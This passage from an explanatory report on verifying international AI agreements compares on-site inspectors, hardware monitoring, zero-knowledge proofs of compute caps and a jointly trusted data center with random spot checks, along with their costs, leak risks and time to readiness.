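| Staff interviews | Inspectors question employees and compare their answers | Coach employees in advance |
| Intelligence gathering | Spies and satellites look for hidden work | Conceal sites and communications |

Suppose each approach has a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation. If the six were independent, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 1 − 0.7^6, or 88 percent. But the three hardware approaches are not independent, because a government that can hide a whole building from inspectors defeats all of them at once. The other three would then matter most, as they did when the defector Vladimir Pasechnik helped expose the Soviet biological weapons program.

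Monitoring hardware could also be misused. A device that reads the traffic between chips might copy a company's secrets, and a government that could control chips remotely might shut down a rival's hospitals or factories. Each side would want to inspect the devices' design and take apart a random sample before letting any into its data centers.

### Proving that a rule was kept

The mathematical technique closest to what an agreement needs is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Ann has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. She wants to convince a color-blind friend that they are different colors without telling him which is which. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and chooses whether to swap them. When he shows them again, Ann says whether he did.

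If the balls were the same color, she would have to guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, her friend can be almost certain that the colors differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

An AI developer could use a more complicated version of this to prove that it had obeyed a limit on computing power. It would first publish a digital fingerprint of its complete training record, so it could not change the record later. It would then produce a proof that the recorded training used fewer than 10^26 operations and produced a particular model. Rivals could check the proof without learning the developer's training method or data.

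Producing the proof takes far more computing than the training itself. Kaizen, a system that cryptographers described in 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million parameters. A frontier model may have 100,000 times as many parameters and take hundreds of thousands of steps. The computing needed for proofs has been falling, but it would have to fall enormously further before they could cover a whole frontier training run.

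A zero-knowledge proof also works only for a rule that someone can state exactly. A developer could prove that it stayed under a cap or left certain files out of its training data, but not that a safety case was sound or that it followed the spirit of a vague rule, because nobody knows how to express those judgments mathematically.

Neither a proof nor published logs could rule out another training run in a hidden building. A proof would also hide any better algorithm that let a developer pull ahead while staying under the cap, whereas published logs would not.

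### A data center that both sides trust

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a scheme that could avoid much of the overhead of such proofs. Countries would install special-purpose verification hardware in their data centers and build another data center that both sides would check thoroughly. That data center could process secret information without revealing it to either side.

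In one version, the hardware in a country's data centers would store digital fingerprints of the work its chips did. Inspectors would choose some of that work at random, and the country would send the full records to the shared facility. The facility would check the records against the fingerprints and repeat the calculations. It would tell the other side only whether the records passed these checks and whether the work obeyed the rules.

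Random checks could catch a disguised training run without inspectors having to repeat the entire run or understand the training method. In an earlier example, a training run of 10^26 operations used 8 percent of a country's computing power for the year. Suppose the country described this work as answering customers' questions. If inspectors repeated 36 random pieces of the country's work, each from a different time, they would have about a 95 percent chance of choosing at least one piece of the disguised run.

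Two chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation because they round numbers differently or add them in a different order. The facility would have to allow small differences without letting a cheat hide something in them. It would also have to keep the records secret, since a back door in its hardware could expose both countries' research.

### How long would it take to build?

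Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify rules about computing in data centers, but could after five years of serious effort. They are less sure about detecting AI emergencies. They expect only limited success in verifying rules about AI-enabled weapons, because armed forces would not want inspectors to examine the weapons closely.

They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers can split a training run among many small data centers with little loss of efficiency and algorithms may improve rapidly. This makes their conclusion more convincing than one that relied on AI training always needing a few huge sites. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology, and the five years would start only when governments began working on it seriously. If governments started in January 2027, they would finish at the end of 2031, two years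 after the start of the US–China deal in Plan A's scenario.

Inspectors could start much sooner, as the teams at Anthropic and OpenAI show, but they would learn more of the methods.

| | Violations detected | Knowledge leaked | Who must be trusted? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Any that leave signs in the public record, including kinds nobody thought to look for | Most methods, to everyone | The auditors who check that the logs are genuine | Companies could publish methods now, but monitored campuses do not exist |
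| Inspectors | Those they have the time, access and skill to find, including breaches of vague rules | Much to the rival government, and some to others through staff; less if the site is sealed | The inspectors and whoever chooses them | Small voluntary teams are at work, but none acts for a rival state |
| Technical checks | Breaches of exact rules, such as a cap on computing power | Little, if the equipment is secure | The people who make and examine the hardware and software | About five years of serious effort |

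Each approach still depends on finding the chips. Harack and colleagues expect governments to combine several tools because each has weaknesses. For example, monitoring devices could measure how much computing each site does, while inspectors investigate unusual readings and judge safety cases. The inspectors would need to see research only from the sites they were investigating, but a government with something to hide might still dispute the readings rather than let inspectors in.
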